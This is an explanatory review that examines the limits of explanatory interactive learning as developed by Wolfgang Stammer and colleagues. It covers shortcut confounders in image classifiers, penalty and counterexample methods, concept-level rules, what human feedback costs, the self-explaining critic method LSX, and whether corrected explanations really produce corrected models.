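# Criticisms and limits of Wolfgang Stammer's explanatory interactive learning

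## How explanatory interactive learning works

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) trains a machine-learning model by showing a person its prediction and an explanation of that prediction, letting the person correct either one, and revising the model to fit the correction. Teso and Kersting proposed the framework in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018). Wolfgang Stammer has been one of its main developers since 2020. He took his doctorate under Kristian Kersting at the Technical University of Darmstadt and now works at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. On his homepage, Stammer writes that AI systems should explain their decisions in "verifiable, concept-level statements", which are statements about things a person can name, such as a colour or a shape. He also wants people to be able to reply, as they would in a conversation.

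The method exists because ordinary training gives a model examples and right answers but doesn't determine how the model gets from one to the other. The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading the questioner's posture.

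Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same behaviour in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of photographs. The classifier recognised horses very well, but it was relying on a source tag that appeared in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the tag out weakened the prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

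A confounder is a feature, like the tag, that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Ordinary testing tends to miss confounders. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that, in current practice, validation and test pictures usually come from the same pool and so carry the same accidental correlations. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), even models with billions of parameters, trained on vast and varied data, remain vulnerable to confounders.

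### The loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides XIL into four steps: select, explain, obtain and revise. The procedure selects an example, for example at random or because the model is uncertain about it. The model makes a prediction, and a procedure called an explainer shows what the prediction was based on. For images, the explanation is usually an attribution map, which scores each part of the picture by its importance. Some explainers use input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM draws a coarser map from a late layer of the network. LIME switches parts of the input on and off and fits a simple model to the results.

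The person then looks at the picture, the prediction and the map, and gives feedback, usually a mask that marks which parts of the input are relevant or irrelevant. The revision step feeds the mask back into training, and the loop repeats until the interaction budget runs out or the model is good enough.

Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases. If the model's answer and explanation are both right, the person does nothing. If the answer is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, as in any method where people label examples on request, and can ignore the explanation. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the model already has the correct label, so only correcting the explanation gives it new information.

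Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried this on the horse photographs. Their network, trained on five of the PASCAL VOC classes, had also learned to use the source tag. After they retrained it with feedback on the tag's location, the attribution maps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some of that loss may be harmless, because if the test pictures also carry the tag, a network that stops using it loses answers it had been getting right by accident. Accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish this loss from real damage.

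### Penalties, rewards and extra data

Most versions of XIL do the revising through the loss, the number that training tries to make small. They add a second term to the usual one:

total loss = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The constant λ sets how much the explanation counts. The best-known explanation error comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, and goes by the initials RRR. The person's mask has a 1 for every irrelevant feature and a 0 elsewhere. RRR multiplies the mask by the importance of each feature, squares the product and adds up the results:

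explanation error = sum over all features of (mask × importance)²

In the original, a feature's importance is its input gradient, which is the derivative of the sum of the model's log probabilities for all classes with respect to that feature.

For example, a linear model might output a weighted sum of two features, with weights (1, 3). These weights serve as the model's explanation for every input. If a person marks the second feature irrelevant and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9. If training changes the weights to (3, 0.5), the penalty drops to 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025. Tripling the first weight adds nothing to the penalty, because the mask multiplies that weight by zero.

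Now suppose that the second feature is a perfect confounder, so the two features always have the same value in the training data. Weights of (1, 3) and (4, 0) then give identical predictions on every training example, and only the penalty favours (4, 0). The penalty's slope with respect to the second weight shrinks as that weight does, from 0.6 at a weight of 3 to 0.1 at 0.5, so if the confounder improves the training predictions even slightly, the model will still rely on it a little. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty on purpose, since human masks can be imprecise and deleting the marked features would treat every mask as exact.

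λ is hard to choose because the usual method, trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy, will pick the wrong value if the validation set shares the confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equally large, and found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm. Far beyond that, the model stops learning the task and its predictions are no better than chance. With a suitable λ, the method worked well on their Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner whose shade indicates the digit during training but is random at test time. Their network classified 55% of the test digits correctly without the correction and about 96% with masks over the squares, which matched the same network trained on ordinary digits.

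RRR only penalizes a network for relying on the wrong parts of an input. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) instead rewards reliance on the right parts, in models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often give the usual answer whatever the picture shows, for example that bananas are yellow. About 6% of the training data came with maps of the regions people needed to see to answer. HINT adds a loss for every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points on a test where the usual answers no longer work. Stammer's group uses a simpler loss, the squared difference between the attribution map and a mask of the relevant parts.

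Ross and colleagues considered rewards but decided against them, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. A network that learns to use relevant features may also still rely on irrelevant ones. When Friedrich and colleagues hid grey squares in pictures of clothing, an uncorrected network scored 58.3% on clean test pictures. RRR raised the score to 89.4%, while HINT left it at 58.2%. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding was not enough to overcome the confounding squares. This is slightly puzzling, because HINT's squared difference, taken literally, also pulls importance outside the mask towards zero. HINT also did help on handwritten digits, where it raised the score from 78.9% to 96.6%.

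The remaining strategy, from Teso and Kersting, changes the training data instead of the loss. When a person marks part of an input as irrelevant, the procedure makes copies of that example with the marked part randomised or swapped and the label unchanged, and adds these counterexamples to the training set. The confounder no longer predicts the label in the copies. This works with any model, including those without gradients. In a test by Schramowski and colleagues, again on clothing pictures with decoy squares, accuracy was 48% without correction, 82% with one counterexample per training picture and 85% with three, which matched RRR.

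More recent evidence tends to favour changing the data. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted clothing pictures onto photographic backgrounds and added several kinds of shortcut. Their data method, which is related to counterexamples, also trains the network on the object alone, with everything outside the mask removed. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, whereas losses on the attribution map, whether penalties or rewards, raised it by at most 1.6.

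### The limits of pixel-level correction

The source tag and the grey squares each occupy a distinct patch of the picture, so a person can draw a line around them. Ross and colleagues conceded in 2017 that a mask may be hard to specify when the individual features, such as single pixels, mean little to the person. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) remarks that explanation tools are "not always at the right level of abstraction".

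In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) developed this into a full criticism of the kind of correction they had published a year earlier. Their first example uses images of digits, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours change at test time. A simple network classified 100% of the training digits correctly and 23% of the test digits. Yet when it mistook a zero for a nine, the attribution map highlighted the zero. The network was using the right part of the image but relying on its colour, so a person who saw only that map would have nothing to correct.

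Their main experiment uses CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects in three classes, each with 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test pictures. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and scenes in the second contain a small metal cube and a small sphere. In the training and validation pictures, the large cube is always grey and the small sphere is always metal, but in the test pictures the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be rubber. The third class, a large blue sphere with a small yellow one, has no such confounder.

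A mask can be used to mark the grey cube, but not to mark only its colour as irrelevant, because the cube and its colour cover exactly the same pixels. Whether the cube is marked as relevant or irrelevant, the label applies to both its shape and its colour. Dembinsky and colleagues later found the same problem independently. For one of their shortcuts, a colour cast over the whole image, removing the background gave smaller and less systematic gains because the object itself was still tinted.

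Stammer and colleagues' remedy is a neuro-symbolic model, which first turns the image into named concepts and then reasons over them. Its concept module converts a scene into something like a table, with a row for each object and columns for shape, size, colour, material and position. This module is a Slot Attention network, which divides an image among a fixed number of slots so that each comes to represent one object. The group trained it beforehand on labelled scenes. The reasoning module then predicts the class from the table, using a Set Transformer, a network whose output does not depend on the order of the rows.

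The explanation now attaches to table entries. Integrated Gradients scores each entry by adding up the gradients on the way from an empty table to the actual one. If the model relies on the cube's colour, the entry "grey" gets a high score that a person can see. The person gives feedback as a rule, such as "if an image belongs to class 1, then one object is a large cube". The procedure turns the rule into a mask over the table and applies the same kinds of loss as before. A rule can cover one picture, a whole class or the entire data set, so the person does not have to correct pictures one by one.

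In the comparison, a simulated user gave the image network HINT-style masks of the relevant objects and gave the neuro-symbolic model the true class rules. The table shows accuracy on test pictures without the confounders. CLEVR-Hans7 is a larger set with seven classes, four of them confounded.

| Model | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, uncorrected | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected by masks | 70.8% | 89.3% |
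| Neuro-symbolic model, uncorrected | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Neuro-symbolic model, corrected by rules | 91.3% | 95.0% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the network with masks made its maps show more clearly which objects it was using, but barely changed its test accuracy. Its accuracy on the confounded validation images stayed above 99%. The neuro-symbolic model also relied on the confounders before correction, so representing a scene in concepts doesn't prevent the problem by itself. But the concepts can be used to correct the model, and doing so raised its accuracy by almost ten percentage points. When Stammer and colleagues gave the reasoning module the true table for each scene instead of the concept module's predictions, the corrected model's score was close to perfect, so most of the remaining errors began in perception.

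On CLEVR-Hans7, however, the masks improved results by 4.8 points and the rules by only 4.0, although the neuro-symbolic model had less room to improve. Pixel-level correction can evidently help even when some confounders are properties of objects. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the larger set is easier from the start because, with more classes, large grey cubes turn up on their own in scenes outside class 1, which makes grey a less reliable clue. The case against masks is therefore strongest when the confounder predicts the class almost perfectly.

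The simulated user's rules gave the complete definition of each class, and a person who could write that down for a real task would have little need of a trained classifier. Stammer and colleagues also tested a more realistic correction, one that somebody might make on first noticing the problem. They gave the model a single global rule, never to use the colour grey, and enforced it with the RRR penalty. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

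Both results can hold only if the model got worse at classes 2 and 3. Overall accuracy is the unweighted average of the three class accuracies, so the average for those two classes must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the corrected scores varied widely over the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points for class 1 and 6.5 overall. Neither class's definition involves grey, but the model may have been using the absence of a grey cube to rule out class 1. The penalty would then have removed that clue along with the shortcut, without replacing it.

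## What human feedback costs and how far a critic model can replace it

XIL depends on a person who notices that the model is relying on a confounder and then marks it, often one image at a time. Most of the experiments behind the method involve no such person. On Decoy-MNIST, a program draws the grey squares, so their positions are known and it can produce a perfect mask for each picture. Friedrich and colleagues gave their six correction methods a mask for every one of the 60,000 training images, and they describe their test of feedback quality as having "no human in the loop". On CLEVR-Hans3, the simulated user supplied the true class rules.

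Such experiments can measure the effect of a correction once someone has made it, but not whether people would find the confounder, how well they would mark it or what their time would cost.

Finding a model's flaw may be the hardest part of correcting it. In XIL the machine usually chooses which images the person sees. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) relays an argument that this favours items that are easy to learn, so people may end up trusting the model too much. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) warns that even accurate explanations can give a "deceptively optimistic" picture if they cover only some of the model's behaviour. Explanations do sometimes reveal unknown flaws, though. When Friedrich and colleagues corrected a network that relied on coloured patches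 in photographs of skin lesions, they noticed a second confounder in its attribution maps, the dark corners of the pictures.

### Few masks and half masks

Friedrich and colleagues also tested how many masks the methods need. They trained on all the images but supplied masks for only a random subset. To overcome the confounder on Decoy-MNIST, RRR needed only a few dozen masks, at most about one per thousand images, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

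This result favors XIL, but Decoy-MNIST is an easy case. The square always has the same size and sits in one of four corners, so a few dozen masks cover every position several times. A confounder that changes shape and place from picture to picture would probably require more masks.

Another test used masks that covered only half of the correct area. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each method gained over the uncorrected network, on digits and on clothing.

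| Method | Digits, half masks | Digits, full masks | Clothing, half masks | Clothing, full masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.6 | +19.9 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | +9.5 | +18.5 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples | +6.7 | +20.0 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues' conclusion that the methods are generally robust to the quality of feedback is too generous. Plain RRR was robust on digits but lost seven points on clothing. The Grad-CAM variant of RRR lost about half of its gain on digits, and counterexamples lost two thirds of theirs on digits and nearly nine tenths on clothing.

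Friedrich and colleagues point out the problem with counterexamples. If the mask covers only half of the square, the corrected copy still contains the other half, and the network can keep using its shade to predict the label. HINT's result on clothing is much harder to explain. It gained 21 points with half masks but nothing with full masks, which provide more information. Its failure with full masks may be due more to tuning than to the idea of rewarding relevant features.

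A half mask is also a simple kind of mistake, because it never marks anything it shouldn't, whereas a person may mark the wrong object or miss the confounder altogether. Teso and colleagues expect people's corrections to be noisy, especially those from non-experts. They point out that an explanation carries more information than a label, so errors in it can do damage in more ways.

### The price of a correction

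Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, use prices from Amazon's data-labelling service to estimate the cost of this work at 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a bounding box, a rectangle around part of the image. In their experiments, training with labels and boxes reached the same accuracy as training with labels alone using at most a third as many images, and sometimes only a tenth when the data set was very small. They conclude that buying both is more cost-efficient than buying more labels.

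A threefold saving in images doesn't cover the cost of the boxes. Tao and Shokri compare the price of a box with the price of a label but never add the two. An image with both costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as an image with only a label, so the saving in images has to be fourfold to break even. At threefold, 100 images with labels and boxes cost $4.80, while 300 images with only labels cost $3.60.

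In their tests on simple drawings of foxes and cats, adding boxes to the labels saved money when there were few images but not as the data set grew. With 50 images, labels and boxes gave 75.0% accuracy for $2.40, while labels alone needed 500 images, at $6.00, to do as well. With 500 images, labels and boxes gave 87.4% for $24.00, but labels alone gave 88.1% with 1,500 images for $18.00. On a second task, judging whether a triangle points up or down, the saving stayed above fourfold for training sets of up to 100 images.

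These savings also come from Tao and Shokri's own method, which trains the network to produce similar internal features for the whole picture and for the marked region alone. For comparison, they tested the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which rarely did better than labels.

Feedback costs much less if most images need no mask. At the same prices, labelling all 60,000 Decoy-MNIST images would cost $720 and masking them all another $2,160, but 50 masks would cost only $1.80. Feedback on concepts could reduce the work further. One rule of the kind Stammer and colleagues use can replace many masks, and Teso and colleagues describe a method that lets a person reject a learned concept with a single click, which corrects every image containing it. The main expense would then be finding the confounder, which these prices leave out. The prices are also for crowd workers, and a dermatologist's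 time costs far more.

Comparing the prices of extra labels and explanations only makes sense if the labels can do the same job. They can't when every training image contains the confounder, because more images from the same source repeat the same misleading clue. Tao and Shokri tested this by adding a square to the top left corner of every fox image and the top right corner of every cat image. With labels alone, accuracy on clean images was 62% after training on 50 images and 60% after training on 1,000 (guessing would give 50%). With boxes, it was about 73% at both sizes.

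### Feedback from real people

Real users have corrected a model through its explanations in EluciDebug, a system Todd Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015. It sorted emails with a simple word-based classifier, showed users which words had influenced each decision, and let them raise or lower a word's importance. According to Teso and colleagues, this helped users understand the system better and adapt it to their needs more quickly. But EluciDebug's users changed the model's weights directly. In most XIL, a person's mask only influences a further round of training, so success with EluciDebug doesn't guarantee success with those methods.

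Pesenti and colleagues examined a more specific question: whether the order in which people see a model's good and bad explanations distorts their feedback. Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2021, Mahsan Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw correct decisions first relied on the system too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw errors first underestimated it. Participants in that study couldn't correct the system. In 2020, Donald Honeycutt and colleagues let people make corrections. This lowered their trust in the model, but the order made no significant difference.

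Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments, with 359 and 354 participants recruited online. Participants saw blurred photographs of people, each with a box that supposedly showed where the model had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was right in 60% of the 40 pictures overall. For one group, the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, for another it fell by the same amount, and for a third it stayed constant. In the second experiment, participants had a first session with a model that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They were then told that their feedback had updated the model, and everyone got the same second session.

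The order in which people saw the model's errors hardly mattered. Pesenti and colleagues found that people's boxes covered an average of 75% or 76% of the true face area in every group of the first experiment, and 78% in every group of the second. When the model's box was wrong and the picture was difficult, people who had seen many errors early on agreed with the model slightly less. Their boxes overlapped with the model's by 19% on average, against 24% in the other two groups. This effect did not carry over from one session to the next, and people's stated trust in the model did not depend on the order either.

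For XIL, the overall quality of the feedback may matter more than the order effects. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face in easy pictures but only 62% in difficult ones, even though faces are a very familiar target. On average, real feedback fell between the half masks and the full masks of the simulations. An important difference is that participants couldn't resize the box, so whenever it missed part of the face, it also covered something else.

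The task was also easier than real debugging in one respect, because participants knew the box was supposed to enclose a face and didn't have to discover a confounder. The classifier was fictitious and feedback never changed it, so the experiments can't show whether corrections of this quality would repair a real model.

### A critic in place of the person

Stammer's own response to the cost of human feedback is to have a second model provide some of it. *Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, called LSX. The main model, the learner, first trains on its task in the ordinary way (fit), then produces explanations for a set of images (explain). The second model, the critic, measures how useful these explanations are for the same task (reflect). The learner then trains again on both the original task and the critic's feedback (revise). The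 last three steps can repeat, and after training only the learner makes predictions.

In the version for ordinary image networks, the explanation is an attribution map that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The critic is a network of the same design as the learner. It trains for one pass on the maps, trying to predict the class of the image behind each one, and its error takes the place of the human mask in the loss:

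total loss = learner's prediction error + λ × critic's error on the learner's explanations

Stammer and colleagues set λ to 100 or more so that the learner doesn't concentrate on its predictions and neglect its explanations.

The neuro-symbolic version works with rules. It takes the table entries that matter most to the learner, such as "cube" or "grey", and combines them into many candidate rules for each class. The critic is a logical reasoner that checks how well each rule fits the images:

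score of a rule = probability that it holds in images of the class − probability that it holds in images of other classes

The revise step then trains the learner to rely on the entries in the best rule for each class.

Stammer and colleagues tested both versions on confounded data. In one setting, the learner and the critic saw only confounded images. In the other, the critic received some clean images. The ordinary model trained on those images too, to keep the comparison fair. The table shows accuracy on test images without the confounders.

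| Training | Decoy-MNIST | CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confounded images only | 63.5% | 86.0% |
| LSX, confounded images only | 79.0% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary, with some clean images | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| LSX, with clean images for the critic | 88.4% | 95.6% |

Without clean images or human masks, LSX gained 15.5 points on Decoy-MNIST and 4.9 on CLEVR-Hans3. The CLEVR-Hans3 gain is uncertain because the scores had a standard deviation of more than four points across runs. The Decoy-MNIST gain is clear, but the same kind of network scored 98.7% on ordinary digits, so LSX recovered less than half of the points lost to the confounder. In the experiments of Friedrich and colleagues, RRR with a full set of masks recovered the entire loss.

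It is puzzling that LSX helps here at all, because the critic trains or scores rules on confounded data, where the confounder predicts the class very well. For example, the rules "a large cube and a large cylinder" and "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" hold equally often in the first class during training, because every large cube in that class is grey. In the other classes, adding "grey" cannot make the rule hold more often. By the critic's formula, the confounded rule should therefore score at least as well as the correct one.

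One possible answer is that the probabilities come from an imperfect perception module, so each extra condition adds another chance of a low value, which could favour the shorter rule. But this would favour any shorter rule, including one based on a confounder. The image version raises the same question, because a map that highlighted only the grey square would still contain its shade, from which the critic could predict the class.

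Stammer and colleagues hypothesise that the critic's feedback acts as a regulariser, an extra constraint that steers training towards some solutions over others, and that it guides the learner towards more distinct and task-relevant features. They say this needs formal investigation. The hypothesis fits their finding that explanations for different classes became easier to tell apart. It doesn't explain why the learner would favour other features over the confounder, because on the critic's data the confounder is as relevant to the task as any other feature. LSX also failed to help on Color-MNIST, where the confounder is the colour of the digit itself.

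A test with a critic that guesses at random gives some evidence that the feedback matters. On 3,000 ordinary digits, accuracy was 93.8% without LSX, 94.3% with it and 93.1% with the random critic, so the extra training alone does not produce the gain. The random critic left accuracy slightly below the ordinary level, by more than the variation between runs, although Stammer and colleagues interpret the result as a lower bound where the learner falls back to its ordinary performance when the critic is useless. The digits had no grey squares, so the test can't resolve the puzzle about confounders.

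Very small data sets are also a problem for LSX. With 300 digits it gained only 0.3 points, and with 30 bird photographs accuracy fell from 66.0% to 63.8%, though the runs varied by more than that. Stammer and colleagues think the critic may pick a bad rule, which the revise step then forces on the learner. Human feedback helped much more with equally little data. Tao and Shokri used 30 photographs from the same bird collection for a different task, telling two similar species apart, and boxes around the beaks raised accuracy from 62.7% to 77.7%. A person who marks a beak adds knowledge that the photographs and labels don't contain, so a critic trained on the same data can't supply it.

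The image version of LSX is also more than 200 times slower than ordinary training, taking about 0.71 seconds per batch of images instead of 0.003. Stammer and colleagues say that better code would reduce this, but the main cause of the slowdown is retraining the critic during the learner's own training. For comparison, RRR took about five times as long as ordinary training in tests by Friedrich and colleagues.

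Some forms of LSX still use human work, but at an earlier stage. In a third version, which answers questions about pictures, the critic scores the learner's explanations by how closely they match human-written ones. In the setting with clean data, somebody has to supply the clean images, and these helped more than the critic did. Stammer and colleagues took 1,024 of them from the Decoy-MNIST test set and 150 from the CLEVR-Hans3 test set. Adding them to ordinary training raised accuracy on Decoy-MNIST from 63.5% to 86.9%, compared with 79.0% for LSX without them. Giving them to the critic instead added another 1.5 points on Decoy-MNIST, which is within the variation between runs, and 4.4 points on CLEVR-Hans3.

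To collect such images for a real task, someone would have to know the confounder, or at least have a source of images without it. Stammer and colleagues write that the explanations of a model trained with LSX aren't guaranteed to match human knowledge, so people still have to check them and correct them where needed.

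## Whether a corrected explanation means a corrected model

XIL changes a model by changing its explanations, so it only works if the two are closely connected. That connection can fail in three ways: the explainer may misrepresent what the model uses, the penalty may fix the model's behaviour only on the training examples, or accuracy may rise for reasons unrelated to what the person marked.

### Explainers that disagree

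An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model uses. RRR trains a network to make one explainer's values small, so a low value from that explainer afterwards is weak evidence that the correction worked. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also checked their corrected networks with explainers that were not used in the correction.

Their wrong-reason score is the share of the confounder's area that an attribution map highlights. They drop negative importance values, rescale the rest to between 0 and 1, and count a pixel as highlighted if its value exceeds a threshold, such as the average across all test-set maps. The table shows the scores on Decoy-MNIST.

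| Network | Test accuracy | Score by input gradients | Score by Grad-CAM | Score by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

(The paper abbreviates input gradients as "IG". In Stammer's 2021 paper on concepts, the explainer is Integrated Gradients, which usually goes by the same initials, so the two sets of results are easy to confuse.)

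RRR looks perfect when measured with input gradients, the explainer it trained on, but LIME still highlights about a third of the square. The version of RRR that trains on Grad-CAM also scores best when measured with Grad-CAM. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer and say it is expected because the method minimises exactly those values.

The other results suggest that RRR did more than hide the confounder from one explainer. The squares have random shades at test time, so a network that still relied on them would lose accuracy, but RRR's 98.8% equals the accuracy of the same network trained without squares. Grad-CAM and LIME also give RRR similar scores to counterexamples, which correct the network through its data, with no explainer in the loss. This holds for both clothing and digits. RRR does seem to have corrected the network, though its score of zero overstates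 by how much.

LIME's 32.1%, by contrast, may overstate how much the network relies on the square. Friedrich and colleagues give no wrong-reason scores for a network trained without squares, so it's unclear how much of the corner LIME would highlight anyway.

HINT is a more worrying case, because judging its two corrections by their attribution maps would favor the wrong one. Although HINT trains on Grad-CAM, its Grad-CAM score on digits worsened from 38.7% to 46.8% (lower is better), while accuracy recovered almost completely. On clothing, the score improved from 34.8% to 27.8%, but accuracy stayed at 58%.

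Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their study assumes the explainers are correct, and they describe whether this is true as an open question. They also found that different explainers sometimes gave opposing maps for the same network. They suggest training on a mixture of explainers, which would make it harder for a model to satisfy one and not the others. This mixture wouldn't help with errors that the explainers share.

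### Between the training points

Even a perfectly faithful explainer would not guarantee that a corrected explanation means a corrected model. RRR penalises the slope of the model's output at the training examples, and the slope there doesn't determine how the output changes further away.

Suppose a model has learned f = x₁ + 4 sin²(πx₂), and a person has marked x₂ irrelevant. In the training data, x₂ is always a whole number, so the model predicts x₁. The slope with respect to x₂ is 4π sin(2πx₂), which is zero at every whole number, so the penalty is zero. But at x₂ = 0.5, the prediction rises by 4. The slope is zero there too, so even an input-gradient explanation of the failing case would show no reliance on x₂.

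Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) develop this objection in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* and name Stammer's 2021 method among the approaches it concerns. Their first theorem is about Gaussian processes, models with an explicit setting for how quickly the fitted function can change. If the slope with respect to an irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the theorem gives a lower bound on how much the prediction still changes when that feature changes. The bound grows with the size of the feature's change and shrinks as the function becomes smoother.

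Making the function very smooth would therefore solve the problem, but it would also limit how the model can respond to the relevant features. Setting smoothness separately for each feature would avoid this. Heo and colleagues note that for neural networks, only overall smoothness can be controlled in practice, for example by penalizing large weights.

The proof covers two input features and uses an approximation that holds only when the move is much smaller than the distance to the training points, so it is more useful for showing what the problem depends on than for estimating its size in a real network. Heo and colleagues add a similar result for two-layer neural networks, where the possible change grows with the size of the weights. They also trained a small network on points in a plane. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant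 feature near the training points, but it curved between them. It straightened only when they added strong smoothing.

The objection probably applies less to Stammer's concept tables, which Heo and colleagues didn't test. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a whole path, so if the entries contribute independently, a score of zero for "grey" means the prediction is the same whether grey is absent or present. Entries for colour and shape are usually close to 0 or 1, so the model's behaviour between those values rarely matters. But entries can also interact, in which case grey might still affect predictions for combinations that never occurred in training.

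The remedy that Heo and colleagues propose uses the same masks in a different way. During training, they change the features marked irrelevant and require the network to keep giving the right answer. The simplest version adds random noise. A stronger one searches for the change that does the most damage:

total loss = prediction error + α × worst prediction error after changing the masked features

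In the example above, training would now include values such as x₂ = 0.5, where the wrong prediction increases the loss. Adding such values is closely related to using Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, which also alter the marked part and keep the label. So the theorem is an argument against correcting models through their slopes, but XIL already had counterexamples as an alternative.

Heo and colleagues tested the remedy on a much harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the picture and randomly swaps places with the digit. They also tested it on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where ordinary networks rely on the background, and replaced that background with a uniform colour at test time. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes and for the worst class.

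| Training | Digits, average | Digits, worst | Leaves, average | Leaves, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% | 10.5% | 71.3% | 54.8% |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 72.5% | 46.2% | 72.4% | 68.2% |
| Random noise | 29.5% | 19.5% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| Worst-case changes | 67.6% | 51.4% | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| Worst-case changes and penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% | 79.4% | 76.7% |

On leaves, worst-case changes beat the gradient penalty by ten points for the worst class. They also did better on skin lesions. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, they made the network less sensitive to irrelevant regions and lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 93.8%, while the penalty lowered it to 88.3%. The penalty's larger drop would be expected if it smooths the network too much.

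On digits, neither approach was enough by itself. To find out why, Heo and colleagues compared the networks' slopes under the penalty and under a version of their remedy that computes limits on how far the output can move. Relative to its response to the digit, the penalised network relied on the decoy about five times as much. Its typical slope on the decoy half was 0.26 of its slope on the digit half, compared with 0.05 under the remedy. In absolute terms, the slope on the decoy half was far smaller with the penalty (0.0023, against 6.7 with the remedy), but the penalty had also flattened the network's response to the digit.

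The remedy works less well when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model with D irrelevant features, each of which predicts the answer exactly, and one relevant feature that is slightly noisy. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant one gets a weight of K/(K + D), where K is larger when the relevant feature is less noisy. With K = 10, its weight is 0.5 when there are ten irrelevant features and 0.1 when there are ninety. The weight falls because the model can average over the irrelevant features, which cancels out the added noise. A decoy that covers half a picture provides hundreds of such features.

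Searching for the worst change also slows training. On skin lesions, training took 4.9 times as long as usual, compared with 2.3 times for the penalty alone and 7.0 times for the two together. The experiments used complete masks, and half masks would probably hurt this remedy for the same reason they hurt counterexamples.

### Feedback with the wrong content

Even when a correction raises accuracy on clean data, the person's feedback may not be the cause. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by giving HINT deliberately bad feedback on its original task, answering questions about pictures. Their network answered 40.1% of the test questions correctly without HINT, 48.2% with human maps of the relevant regions, 48.0% with those maps inverted to reward attention to irrelevant regions, and 48.1% with random maps. A second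 method, Self-Critical Reasoning, showed the same pattern, and the differences between good and bad feedback were not statistically significant for either method.

The reason seems to lie in the test, whose makers deliberately gave it a different mix of answers from the training data. For yes-or-no questions, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so anything that weakens the network's tendency to answer "no" raises the score. HINT's accuracy rose from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes-or-no questions, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with numerical answers. Its accuracy on the training data fell by ten points.

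Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the feedback with a crude penalty that pushes the network towards scoring every possible answer zero. Applying it to just 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

The human maps brought the network's ranking of regions closer to the human ranking than random maps did, although the correlation was still only 0.10. Only 30% of the network's correct answers depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. The explanations improved a little while accuracy improved a lot, and the control experiments suggest that the better explanations didn't cause the gain in accuracy.

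Later work attributes some of the problem to the tests rather than the methods. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined four tests used to check whether a network relies on the relevant part of a picture. They found that networks could do well on all four without relying on that part. On one test, a standard network answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but in two thirds of those cases it wasn't relying properly on the relevant objects.

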